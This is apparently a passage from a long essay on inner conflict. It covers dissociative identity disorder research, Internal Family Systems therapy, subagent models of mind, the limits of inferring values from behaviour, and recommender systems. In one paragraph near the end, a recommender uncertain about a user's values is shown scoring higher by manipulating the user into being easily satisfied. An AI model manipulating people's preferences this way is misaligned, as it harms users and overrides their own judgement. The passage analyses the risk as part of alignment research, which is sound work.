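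Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues tested conscious memory in patients from an Australian hospital programme (*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, 2021). In one identity, patients heard a short story, for example about feeding ducks in a park, and repeated each sentence as if it had happened to them. They then switched identity and heard a different story. About 45 minutes later they switched back, recalled what they could, and picked out sentences from the stories among decoys. A second experiment replaced the stories with tasks, such as tracing a picture of a dog or colouring in shapes.

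For comparison, the researchers tested actors imitating the disorder, with a $50 voucher for the most convincing. They also tested people who had heard one story or done one set of tasks, and people who had heard both stories or done both sets. The table shows how much of the material each group recognised.

| Group | Story, same identity | Story, other identity | Tasks, same identity | Tasks, other identity |
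|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (12 for stories, 14 for tasks) | 67% | 35% | 79% | 38% |
| Actors | 83% | 1% | 92% | 3% |
| People given the first set only | 86% | 2% | 89% | 10% |
| People given both sets | 84% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

The patients recognised more than a third of what they said they could not remember, while people who had never encountered the material recognised almost none of it. The actors exaggerated the memory loss by denying nearly everything, so the patients were not simply doing what the actors did. The patients still recognised much less than people who had been given both sets, so switching identity did make a difference. Generally poor memory explains some of this gap, since the patients did worse than the other groups even on material from the same identity.

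Marsh and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in what patients believe about their memory. Someone convinced that another identity's memories are out of reach may not search for them, or may not accept the memories that come to mind as their own. This would explain why the patients did worst when they had to search their memory without help, recalling only 8% of the other identity's story. But nobody measured these beliefs in the experiments. The patients also had to be stable enough to switch identities on request, so they may not be typical.

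According to Bachrach and Huntjens, two decades of such tests have found that knowledge, including skills, facts and material about trauma, passes between identities. Rafaële Huntjens is an author of the review and of both experiments, but a separate team, Kong, Allen and Glisky, also found transfer in 2008. The patients have information but sincerely report that they lack it, which is almost the reverse of P.S., the split-brain boy who made up a reason for choosing the shovel.

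### Trauma, suggestion or moods

According to the trauma model, severe abuse or neglect in early childhood causes the disorder in people who are prone to dissociation. A child who depends on an abuser may cope by detaching from what is happening. In one version of the model, called structural dissociation, the personality then divides into parts that remain fixed in the traumatic past and parts that run daily life without knowing about that past.

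Patients' histories are the main evidence for the trauma model, and most patients date their first symptoms to between the ages of five and eight. But they report this as adults, and no study has followed children forward to see who develops the disorder. Memories also cross the supposed barriers between identities, which counts against a divided personality. A review of 33 brain studies found no distinctive region or set of regions behind dissociative symptoms. Therapy built on the trauma model begins with a long period of stabilisation. In the studies that Bachrach and Huntjens collected, it reduced dissociative symptoms by 0 to about 0.4 standard deviations.

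According to the sociocognitive model, patients' distress is real, but they interpret it as separate identities. It holds that people with unstable moods and an uncertain sense of who they are learn from films, websites and suggestive therapists to think of themselves as several people. The memory results fit this model well. So does a small study of the Unified Protocol, a treatment in which therapists teach patients to manage emotions and don't treat identities as persons. Six months after treatment, none of the five patients met the criteria for the disorder. They still noticed different states but described them as aspects of themselves. The study had no comparison group, and the model doesn't explain why only some of the people who see such films come to feel divided.

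The schema-mode model includes ideas from both. A mode is a passing combination of feelings, thoughts and behaviour, such as a frightened, childlike state or a harshly self-critical one. Everyone has modes, but in people with this disorder the shifts between them are abrupt, and a habit of avoiding painful memories makes the modes feel like strangers. In support of the model, one study found that patients' personality traits and beliefs about themselves resembled those of people with borderline and avoidant personality disorders. A therapy based on the model takes 222 sessions over three years. In a study of this therapy, six of the eight patients followed up no longer met the criteria for the disorder. Huntjens led that study, which also had no comparison group.

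The trauma and sociocognitive models are less opposed than they once were. Recent versions of the sociocognitive model include the claim that many patients suffered trauma, and recent versions of the trauma model include other contributing factors. Trauma could be a cause of the disorder even if the theory of structural dissociation is wrong about what trauma produces. Only that theory requires anything like separate agents, and the memory experiments are stronger evidence against it than against the other models.

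### Managers, firefighters and exiles

Therapists who use the newer treatments for dissociative identity disorder avoid speaking of identities as persons, but Internal Family Systems, a popular therapy for people with and without a diagnosis, encourages therapists to speak of inner parts in roughly that way. Its founder, the American family therapist Richard Schwartz, was treating young people with bulimia in the early 1980s. McAllen (2025) recounts in *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy* that these patients described an inner critic that attacked them, a part that then felt worthless, and a binge that rescued them from that feeling. Schwartz concluded that everyone has such parts. In an interview with Kseib (2021), *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, he described them as inborn sub-personalities that trauma forces out of their natural roles.

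The therapy sorts troubled parts by what they do. Exiles hold the pain of past events that the person could not cope with. Managers try to prevent situations that would bring up that pain, and firefighters suppress it when it comes up anyway. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), the researcher Kaj Sotala gives the example of someone with an exile from earlier romantic rejections. A manager keeps them from asking anyone out, and after a rejection a firefighter gets them to drink. Schwartz believes that beneath these parts everyone has a calm, curious and compassionate Self.

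In a session, the client separates from a part, perhaps by picturing it at a distance, and asks what it fears would happen if it stopped doing its job. Once the protective parts allow it, the client comforts the exile and shows it that the danger has passed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* describes a client who looks inward for whatever is sabotaging a relationship and finds a snake called Sabby, who has been guarding against heartbreak since the last breakup. The client is supposed to discover Sabby rather than invent her, and to find out whether she accepts a bargain rather than decide for her. Schwartz insists that parts are not "simply metaphors".

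*A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) compared two online programmes in 60 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Half were randomly assigned to a group version of Internal Family Systems and half to a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both programmes had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. People in the Internal Family Systems group attended more sessions and were more satisfied. Clinicians' ratings of symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

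With 30 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either programme. The trial also had no untreated group, so the improvement may be partly due to the passage of time, contact with other people or the individual counselling.

Critics worry that the therapy has spread faster than the evidence for it. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, counted 45,764 therapists who mentioned the therapy on one American directory, but only a handful of small studies, which excluded people with psychosis. They fear that dividing the self into parts could further disorient people who already struggle to tell what is real, and they note that former clients have sued practitioners over false memories. The American Psychological Association told McAllen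 that the therapy needs much more research before it could make a recommendation.

### What a cure would prove

Even if a larger trial found that Internal Family Systems works very well, that would not show that parts are agents. The therapy also has people approach memories they usually avoid, in the company of someone sympathetic, and either could help whether or not the mind contains a manager. In the earlier trial, the comparison group improved about as much without talking to parts. A therapy's success can't confirm its theory if treatments based on incompatible theories also succeed, and the five patients on the Unified Protocol lost their diagnosis with therapists who did not treat their identities as persons.

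Clients' reports of parts have a similar weakness, because a therapist who asks what a part is afraid of has already suggested that it exists and has motives. Most people can invent a character with a voice and a history, as novelists do, and some novelists experience their characters as talking back to them.

Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”*, values the method without accepting Schwartz's claim. His example is a "confuser" part that confuses a client whenever something unpleasant comes up. He suggests that at some point, perhaps in childhood, the client happened to become confused while upset and felt better, so the brain learned to repeat the confusion. Talking to the confuser brings this learned rule to mind, where the client's other knowledge can correct it. He thinks it helps to treat the part as a lonely six-year-old, because the client then experiences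 being cared for alongside a memory of being neglected.

### Minds built from smaller pieces

Some theorists have used ideas like these to explain minds in general. The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, another of Sotala's essays, quotes a passage in which Minsky describes trying to work while growing sleepy. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve the same problem, and this made him angry enough to stay awake. Minsky explained that "my agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep."

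Minsky asked why Work didn't simply switch Sleep off, and answered that an animal able to switch off tiredness, hunger or pain would soon die, so evolution removed the direct connections and left only roundabout ones. This explains well why self-control needs tricks, but it doesn't require Work to be a schemer. A single person who can't become angry at will, but knows what makes him angry, would use the same trick.

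Sotala's account relies on global workspace theory, according to which many processes run in the brain at once and a person is conscious only of what enters a small shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he imagines a robot designed this way. One process learns which situations have led to harm and raises an alarm when it detects them. Other processes, called managers, learn to prevent anything that would set off the alarm, and others, called firefighters, try to shut it down. Each process votes for a thought or an intention. The robot picks one at random to enter the workspace, with odds proportional to the votes, and acts on an intention only if it stays there for several steps.

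Suppose the robot acts on an intention only if it wins three draws in a row. A planning process gives two votes to phoning the dentist, and a manager gives six to checking email. In any three draws, the robot has a 1 in 64 chance of phoning and a 27 in 64 chance of checking email. Doubling the planner's votes raises the chance of phoning only to about 6%. The robot would put off the call day after day, even though no process had argued against calling. The process that narrates the robot's actions has access to the intentions but not the votes, so it might attribute the delay to forgetfulness.

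The essay on akrasia extends this account to people. In its example, a man who grew up in a home where disagreement was dangerous learns to say yes to everything. He becomes overwhelmed and learns to avoid people who might ask him for things. When that fails, he becomes exhausted, which gives him an acceptable excuse. In Sotala's view, akrasia is a disagreement between processes, and the person fails to change because some of those processes still expect the change to be harmful. Sotala uses the robot, which is deliberately simpler than a brain, to argue that something like Schwartz's model could be true. Sotala also allows a more passive reading, in which parts are sets of beliefs "accessed one at a time by the same system".

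In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit builds on predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict sensory input and try to reduce the errors. They can do this by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Kulveit proposes that subprograms each track one variable, such as hunger or social status, and predict a desirable value for it. When the actual value differs, the error creates a need to act. The person's behavior emerges from how these subprograms interact. The model does not sharply separate goals from beliefs, so someone who firmly predicts failure may act in ways that bring it about.

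Kulveit calls this a best guess and says he has no formal training in neuroscience. He thinks therapists' sub-personalities are too complex to explain much, since they are nearly whole people, and that many of Minsky's agents are too simple, closer to logic gates. One reader objected that predictive processing adds little to the argument, because the theory describes any system that reduces its prediction errors as an agent, including a whole person.

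### What a part must do to count as a subagent

Many people would say that none of these pieces is an agent. A group of neurons responds to its inputs, and calling it a manager with fears puts a smaller person inside the first one, whose behaviour also needs explaining. The usual reply is that agency is a matter of useful description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Most people can predict a chess program's moves far better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its code. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, however, tells us nothing beyond when it switches on.

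The reply is sound, but it sets a standard for each candidate. A part should count as a subagent if it has a lasting goal and finds another way to reach it when the first is blocked, and if this description predicts the person's behaviour better than a simpler one, such as a habit, a mood or a single agent whose priorities change.

The confuser is not an agent if it only ever causes confusion. Sotala's managers are better candidates because they will support any thought that displaces the feared one, but ordinary learning could produce the same variety if each distraction had brought relief before. A manager would look more like an agent if it used a method that had never brought relief before. Nobody has tested this. Clients in Internal Family Systems therapy describe parts that have goals and bargain over them, but so far the parts have done this only in sessions where someone has asked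 them to.

A hungry mouse that finds one source of food closed will look for another, but this doesn't show that hunger is a separate agent. The whole mouse does the looking, with the same memory and skills that it uses to find water an hour later. Hunger supplies only the target, so the mouse can be described just as well as one agent with changing priorities. The same is true of Kulveit's subprograms, even the one for status, which a person can seek in many ways. The hemispheres of split-brain patients have shown access to separate information but little sign of separate goals. The members of a veto committee aren't separate agents either, since they only represent gaps in a person's preferences.

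The identities in dissociative identity disorder are harder to judge. They could share memories and still have separate goals, just as two people can know the same facts and want different things. Patients report that identities get in each other's way, and Marsh and colleagues excluded some volunteers because a third identity kept interfering. But both memory experiments tested only what patients knew. Better evidence of separate goals would be a patient who, in one identity, repeatedly gave up money to stop herself from doing something in another, while actors imitating the disorder did not.

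Smokers in the Philippines who wanted to quit have already done something similar by depositing money that they would lose if they smoked. They were acting against a later state of their own, and someone who knew that they wanted to quit and expected to weaken could have predicted it. If each state counts as a subagent, it can use all of the person's memory and intelligence while it lasts. The candidates that come closest to passing the test are therefore the same person at different times, rather than small parts inside a person.

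## Inferring what a conflicted person values from what they do

The smokers in the Philippines who staked money on quitting made it fairly clear which of their wishes they sided with. Most people leave weaker evidence, such as what they buy, watch and drink. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring goals from such evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high score. In the inverse problem, the program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued for doing this in a 2000 paper because it might explain how people and animals learn and could give a machine a goal to pursue. A machine that inferred a driver's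 goal could work out what to do on a new road, where copying the driver's movements would fail.

Working backwards from behaviour to rewards requires a rule that leads forwards from rewards to behaviour. If the rule is that people always take the best option, a single slip contradicts it. Researchers therefore often assume that people are noisily rational, with a chance of choosing each option proportional to

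exp(α·value)

The larger α is, the more reliably the person picks the better option. This rule allows for mistakes, but not for someone who usually chooses the worse option, as a person with a strong present bias may.

### One record, three drinkers

The drinker from earlier sections values a drink tonight at 60 and a clear head tomorrow at 100, but discounts anything a day away by half, so at the bar the clear head counts for only 50. If α is 0.085, this person drinks on about 70% of evenings. An observer who knows only this frequency could explain it in at least three ways.

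| Account of the person | Value of a drink | Value of a clear head | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers drinking, but sometimes slips | 60 | 50 | Keep the fridge stocked |
| Prefers a clear head, but is present-biased | 60 | 100 | Keep drink out of reach |
| Changes their mind in good company, which turns up on 70% of evenings | 110 in company, 60 alone | 100 | Ask each evening |

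Watching for another thousand evenings would only make the observer surer of the 70%. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) warned of this problem with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

Other behaviour would help rule out some explanations. Someone who simply prefers drinking would not plan a week ahead to stay sober. Someone who expects good company on most evenings would not pay the barman to refuse them, because they would lose evenings they enjoy. But these inferences rely on assumptions about how plans and payments reflect values, and the record of evenings can't supply those assumptions. The discount rate raises the same difficulty because, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023)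 explains, a researcher must either assume a rate or fit it along with the rewards.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that the problem extends far beyond the example of the three drinkers. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. The person's policy, p(R), is what they would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and ask whether that is enough to work out p and R.

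It isn't, because every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed policy. Three trivial accounts therefore fit anyone at all:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of blind habit.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and gets it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment, and fails perfectly.

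Negating both the planner and the reward in any sensible account also gives an account that predicts the same behavior. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a planner that perfectly maximizes R behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes −R. Likewise, if the drinker's evenings fit a present-biased person who values a clear head, they also fit a person who values hangovers and, with the same present bias, pursues the opposite of what they want.

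Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices. Other ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the person in more situations. The ambiguity here matters and more observation can't remove it, because the accounts disagree about what would be good for the person even though the observer already knows what they would do in every situation.

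Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has a million lines. No account can be much shorter, because running its planner on its rewards reproduces the policy. The blind-habit account needs only a few more lines than the policy itself, so it is close to the simplest possible. A realistic account is probably longer, because it must also state how strong each bias is in each situation, for example that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

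The last step is an argument, not a proof, and the result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gave the true account the shortest description. The sign flip is harder to rule out, because it adds only two minus signs to an account of any length. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no observation changes the relative odds of two theories that make identical predictions. An observer who starts out thinking a person equally likely to love clear heads or hangovers will still think so after watching them for a lifetime.

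### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough. Some seem easy to supply. Hardly anyone wants a hangover for its own sake, and psychologists have good evidence that people overvalue immediate rewards. These two assumptions rule out the explanation that the drinker loves hangovers, and make present bias a plausible one.

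But shared assumptions can be wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), one player repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing payoffs, and another predicted the choices. The predictions fitted a model in which people start with a range of beliefs about the other player's motives and revise them after each choice. Predictors initially expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers minded being ahead more. Assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

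*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) sets out conditions under which a more accurate model of how a person chooses always gives a better estimate of their rewards. In simulations where those conditions were likely to hold, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards. This is reassuring if the model has the drinker's discount rate slightly wrong, but not if it leaves out the possibility of present bias altogether.

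Trusting what people say they want over what they do is itself a normative assumption. A policy includes what a person would say, so their answers are more behaviour to interpret. The assumption is sensible for the smoker but bad for Huckleberry Finn, who sincerely thought he should turn Jim in. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports about their own values also change with the order of the questions.

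Evidence of how a person reasons goes beyond their policy, which describes only what they do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

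This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the code stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The closest evidence so far may be the experiment in which magnetic pulses to the lateral prefrontal cortex made people choose immediate rewards more often without rating them as more attractive. This suggests the region is part of the planner, not the rewards. But that conclusion depends on trusting people's ratings, just as asking them directly what they value does.

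### Building the mistakes into the model

Evans and colleagues gave a program a model of the mistakes people make. Their simulated person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Someone who prefers the café but discounts hyperbolically without foreseeing the effect takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Someone who foresees it takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program compares many possible people, with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and degrees of foresight, and calculates how probable each is given the route.

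In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program estimated a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A version that did not account for present bias concluded that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

The match between the program's judgments and people's is less impressive than it sounds, because 54% of 50 people is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. At most, it shows that the program reasons as people do, not that either is right. When people had no background information, they usually explained the detour without mentioning temptation, for instance by supposing the walker had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed.

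A program could also learn the biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people with five kinds of bias. Assuming perfect choices worked badly when the simulated people were noisy, and assuming noisy choices worked badly when they were not. Learning the bias did about as well as whichever assumption suited the case. Biases can even help an observer who understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker stays away from a hole wherever the rewards near it are, so an observer can't tell from the route which reward the walker prefers. An optimist reveals the preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward.

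Knowing the exact form of the bias may still not be enough to infer what a person values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, but after joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. With these same rewards, a person who sticks to the original plan joins and exercises, one who doesn't foresee the reversal joins but doesn't exercise, and one who does foresee it never joins.

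The drinker can also illustrate the reverse. Suppose the observer knows that k is 1 and has learned from the 70% that, at the bar, drinking is worth 10 more than abstaining. This fits a drink worth 60 and a clear head worth 100, which discounting reduces to 50. It also fits a drink worth 60, a sober evening worth 45 in itself and a clear head worth 10, because 45 + 10/2 is also 50. Without discounting, sobriety is better under the first set of values, by 100 to 60, and drinking is better under the second, by 60 to 55.

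Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises in nearly every situation with a fixed end. Whatever a hyperbolic discounter's true rewards are, other rewards would produce the same behaviour but usually recommend a different plan to anyone who discounts at another rate from one step to the next. Even unlimited data on that behaviour wouldn't show which rewards are the true ones. But the proof allows the value of a clear head to depend on whether the person chose it tonight or a week ago. If the observer assumes that the value is the same in both cases, a choice made a week ahead distinguishes the two drinkers. The one who mainly values the clear head prefers it by 11.1 to 7.5, while the one who values the sober evening still prefers the drink, by 7.5 to 6.7. This is another reason to study the plans people make in advance, although a change of plan may also reflect new information.

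The person may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before realising that they like thrillers most. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best option every time shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. The observer can't be certain of anything more, because someone who always watches thrillers may like every other kind almost as much or not at all.

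If the viewer instead becomes noisily rational about their true tastes, the observer can learn how much they like each genre relative to the others. Someone who watches eight thrillers for every western values thrillers ln(8)/α more than westerns. Their occasional choices of worse options are informative, as they were for the optimist near the hole. Neither assumption suits the drinker, because both treat a long-standing habit as the result of successful learning. Twenty years of drinking would then count as strong evidence that drinking is best.

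### More clicks, less benefit

Online platforms already use behaviour to infer what huge numbers of people want, often by treating time spent as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. In their model, the platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

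Each user in the model has an impulsive system and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive system moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective system wants. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay. Items are worth v on average to the reflective system while it remains interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Time spent on an item has a value of W elsewhere. The user enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, then views another p/(1 − p) out of impulse alone, each at a cost of W. So

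items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the benefit would be negative. The table shows what happens when v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
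| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If visits to a platform grow from five items to nine, the platform cannot tell whether it has nearly doubled the benefit to users or cut it by 40%. If it kept making the feed harder to put down, use would rise until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how hard its feed is to put down, the feed people use most gives them no benefit. Engagement is a good guide to benefit if nothing on the platform is very hard to put down and everything on it is about equally valuable. But engagement can mislead even when users do not act on impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

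Asking users how much they wanted to see can make their values much easier to infer. If users of the nine-item feed say that they wanted to see five, then p/(1 − p) is 4 and p must be 0.8. This calculation assumes that people know and report how much they wanted to see. Even then, a platform should not simply minimise unwanted use, since people who never visit have none. The model also treats the reflective system's wishes as the user's real ones. The next section discusses this normative assumption about which side of the person counts.

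*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) turns the diagnosis into a method for choosing what to recommend. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value. People choose by a weighted average of the two. In the illustrative numbers below, temptation has three quarters of the weight.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
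|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on the platform | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show on the platform | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Cat videos on the platform | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Online gambling elsewhere | 0 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Revising for an exam | 12 | 3 | 5.25 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the lecture achieves nothing, because they will gamble anyway. Recommending the science show keeps them from gambling and gives them 6 units of enrichment. Adding the cat videos to the list reduces this to 1, so an extra option can do harm even though the user is free to ignore it. If the user would otherwise revise, the science show leaves them with 6 fewer units of enrichment, and the lecture is the better recommendation because they will turn it down and revise.

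To tell enrichment from temptation, Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, since people usually think before they rate something. In simulations, their method gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on ratings, clicks, enrichment or temptation alone. It also did better than recommendations based on ratings or clicks in a test using 32 million film ratings. But that dataset did not record which films people had turned down, so the researchers simulated the clicks and assumed that ratings measured enrichment exactly. The results show that the method works for people who behave as the model describes.

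A recommender can also change the people it is learning about. Armstrong and Mindermann show why a system that is uncertain about what people want might score higher by doing so. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to a user's values being fixed and 5% to the user truly wanting whatever the system gets them to choose. Leaving the user alone scores 10 either way. Turning them into someone easily satisfied scores 6 if their values are fixed and 100 if they are not, for an expected score of 10.7. The system would therefore manipulate the user, even though it assigns only a 5% probability to the theory that justifies this.

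Field evidence suggests that what people do on platforms differs from what they say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. Anwar and colleagues describe a study of Twitter by Smitha Milli and co-authors, which compared political tweets selected for engagement with tweets selected to match users' stated preferences. People were more satisfied with the tweets that matched their stated preferences, and these caused fewer negative emotions. The tweets selected for engagement were also more antisocial. In another study, customers of the DVD rental service Quickflix watched films in a different order from the one they had queued them in. None of these findings settles whether people's actions or their stated preferences better reflect what they value, because people may queue or praise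 films they think they ought to like, and a customer's mood can change while a disc is in the post.

One author of *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* by post, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The paper's model explains this by treating the film as high in enrichment and low in temptation, so the author chose it once there was little else to do. But on that flight, the author would also have watched a film that was merely better than doing nothing.

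## Methods for combining conflicting motives into one account of a person's values

Even an observer who correctly inferred all of a person's motives would still have to decide what is good for that person. The drinker from earlier sections values a drink at 60 and a clear head at 100, but halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, and so plans to stay sober but drinks at the bar. An assistant that has to stock the drinker's fridge needs a single answer about what is good for the drinker. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways of reaching one, and each adds a moral assumption that nobody could infer from the drinker's motives.

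### Keeping only the rankings that never change

The most cautious method ranks two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation by the available options and its "ancillary conditions". These are features that may affect what someone picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time of choosing or the order of a list. Hunger isn't an ancillary condition, because it changes what eating is like. Bernheim and Rangel write x P\* y if the person never picks y when x is available.

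P\* never ranks options in a circle, however erratic the choices. Suppose someone offered two options at a time picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when offered all three. Then a P\* b and b P\* c, but a and c have no ranking, because the person has picked each of them when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that, among relations that never overrule a choice, P\* makes the finest distinctions possible.

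P\* doesn't rank the drinker's two options, because the drinker chooses sobriety a week ahead and the drink at the bar. The same would be true if a clear head were worth anything between 60 and 120. Below 60 the drinker would choose the drink however far ahead they decided, and above 120 they would stay sober even at the bar. P\* therefore ranks the options only when the drinker's choices don't conflict.

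The gaps grow with the delay. If someone values everything after today at 95% of its full worth and doesn't discount otherwise, a reward a month away must be nearly five times as large as one today before P\* ranks it higher. The person can foresee that on each later day they would give up 5% of the reward to have the rest at once, so they expect a series of such offers to leave little of it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the method may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

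Bernheim and Rangel would resolve some conflicts between a person's choices by discarding those made when the person misperceives the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel extend this to addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward near drug-related cues. If a bar has this effect on a drinker who chooses sobriety elsewhere, the choices made in the bar are discarded and the method favors sobriety. Without such evidence, one person may hold that the drinker judges better from a distance, and another that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle this. Their method assumes that a choice deserves respect simply because the person made it, and someone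 still has to judge which conditions are irrelevant.

### Correcting the mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In a well-known version, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This method gives a definite answer for a drinker who plans to stay sober, because with complete self-control the drinker would carry out the plan.

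Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake is, but these facts may not settle how much health is worth in terms of enjoyment. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference for a planner to discover.

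The objection is strong for Joe but weaker for the drinker. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. They also allow that a model with a far-sighted system and an impulsive one is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. A drinker who plans to stay sober and regrets each lapse is more like these drug users than like Joe. But the evidence in that case comes from the drinker's own attempts to stop, and a theory of rational choice adds little to it.

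A drinker who discounts at a constant rate is consistent whether they always stay sober or always drink, so consistency alone can't show which preference is the mistake. The same difficulty faces Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), who argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* for aligning AI systems with stated principles instead of observed behaviour, because people are better at defining rational principles than at following them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together. But the drinker's attitudes would fit together equally well if the drinker gave up the plan to stay sober or gave up drinking. Purification favours sobriety only by assuming that the plan belongs to the person and the craving interferes with it.

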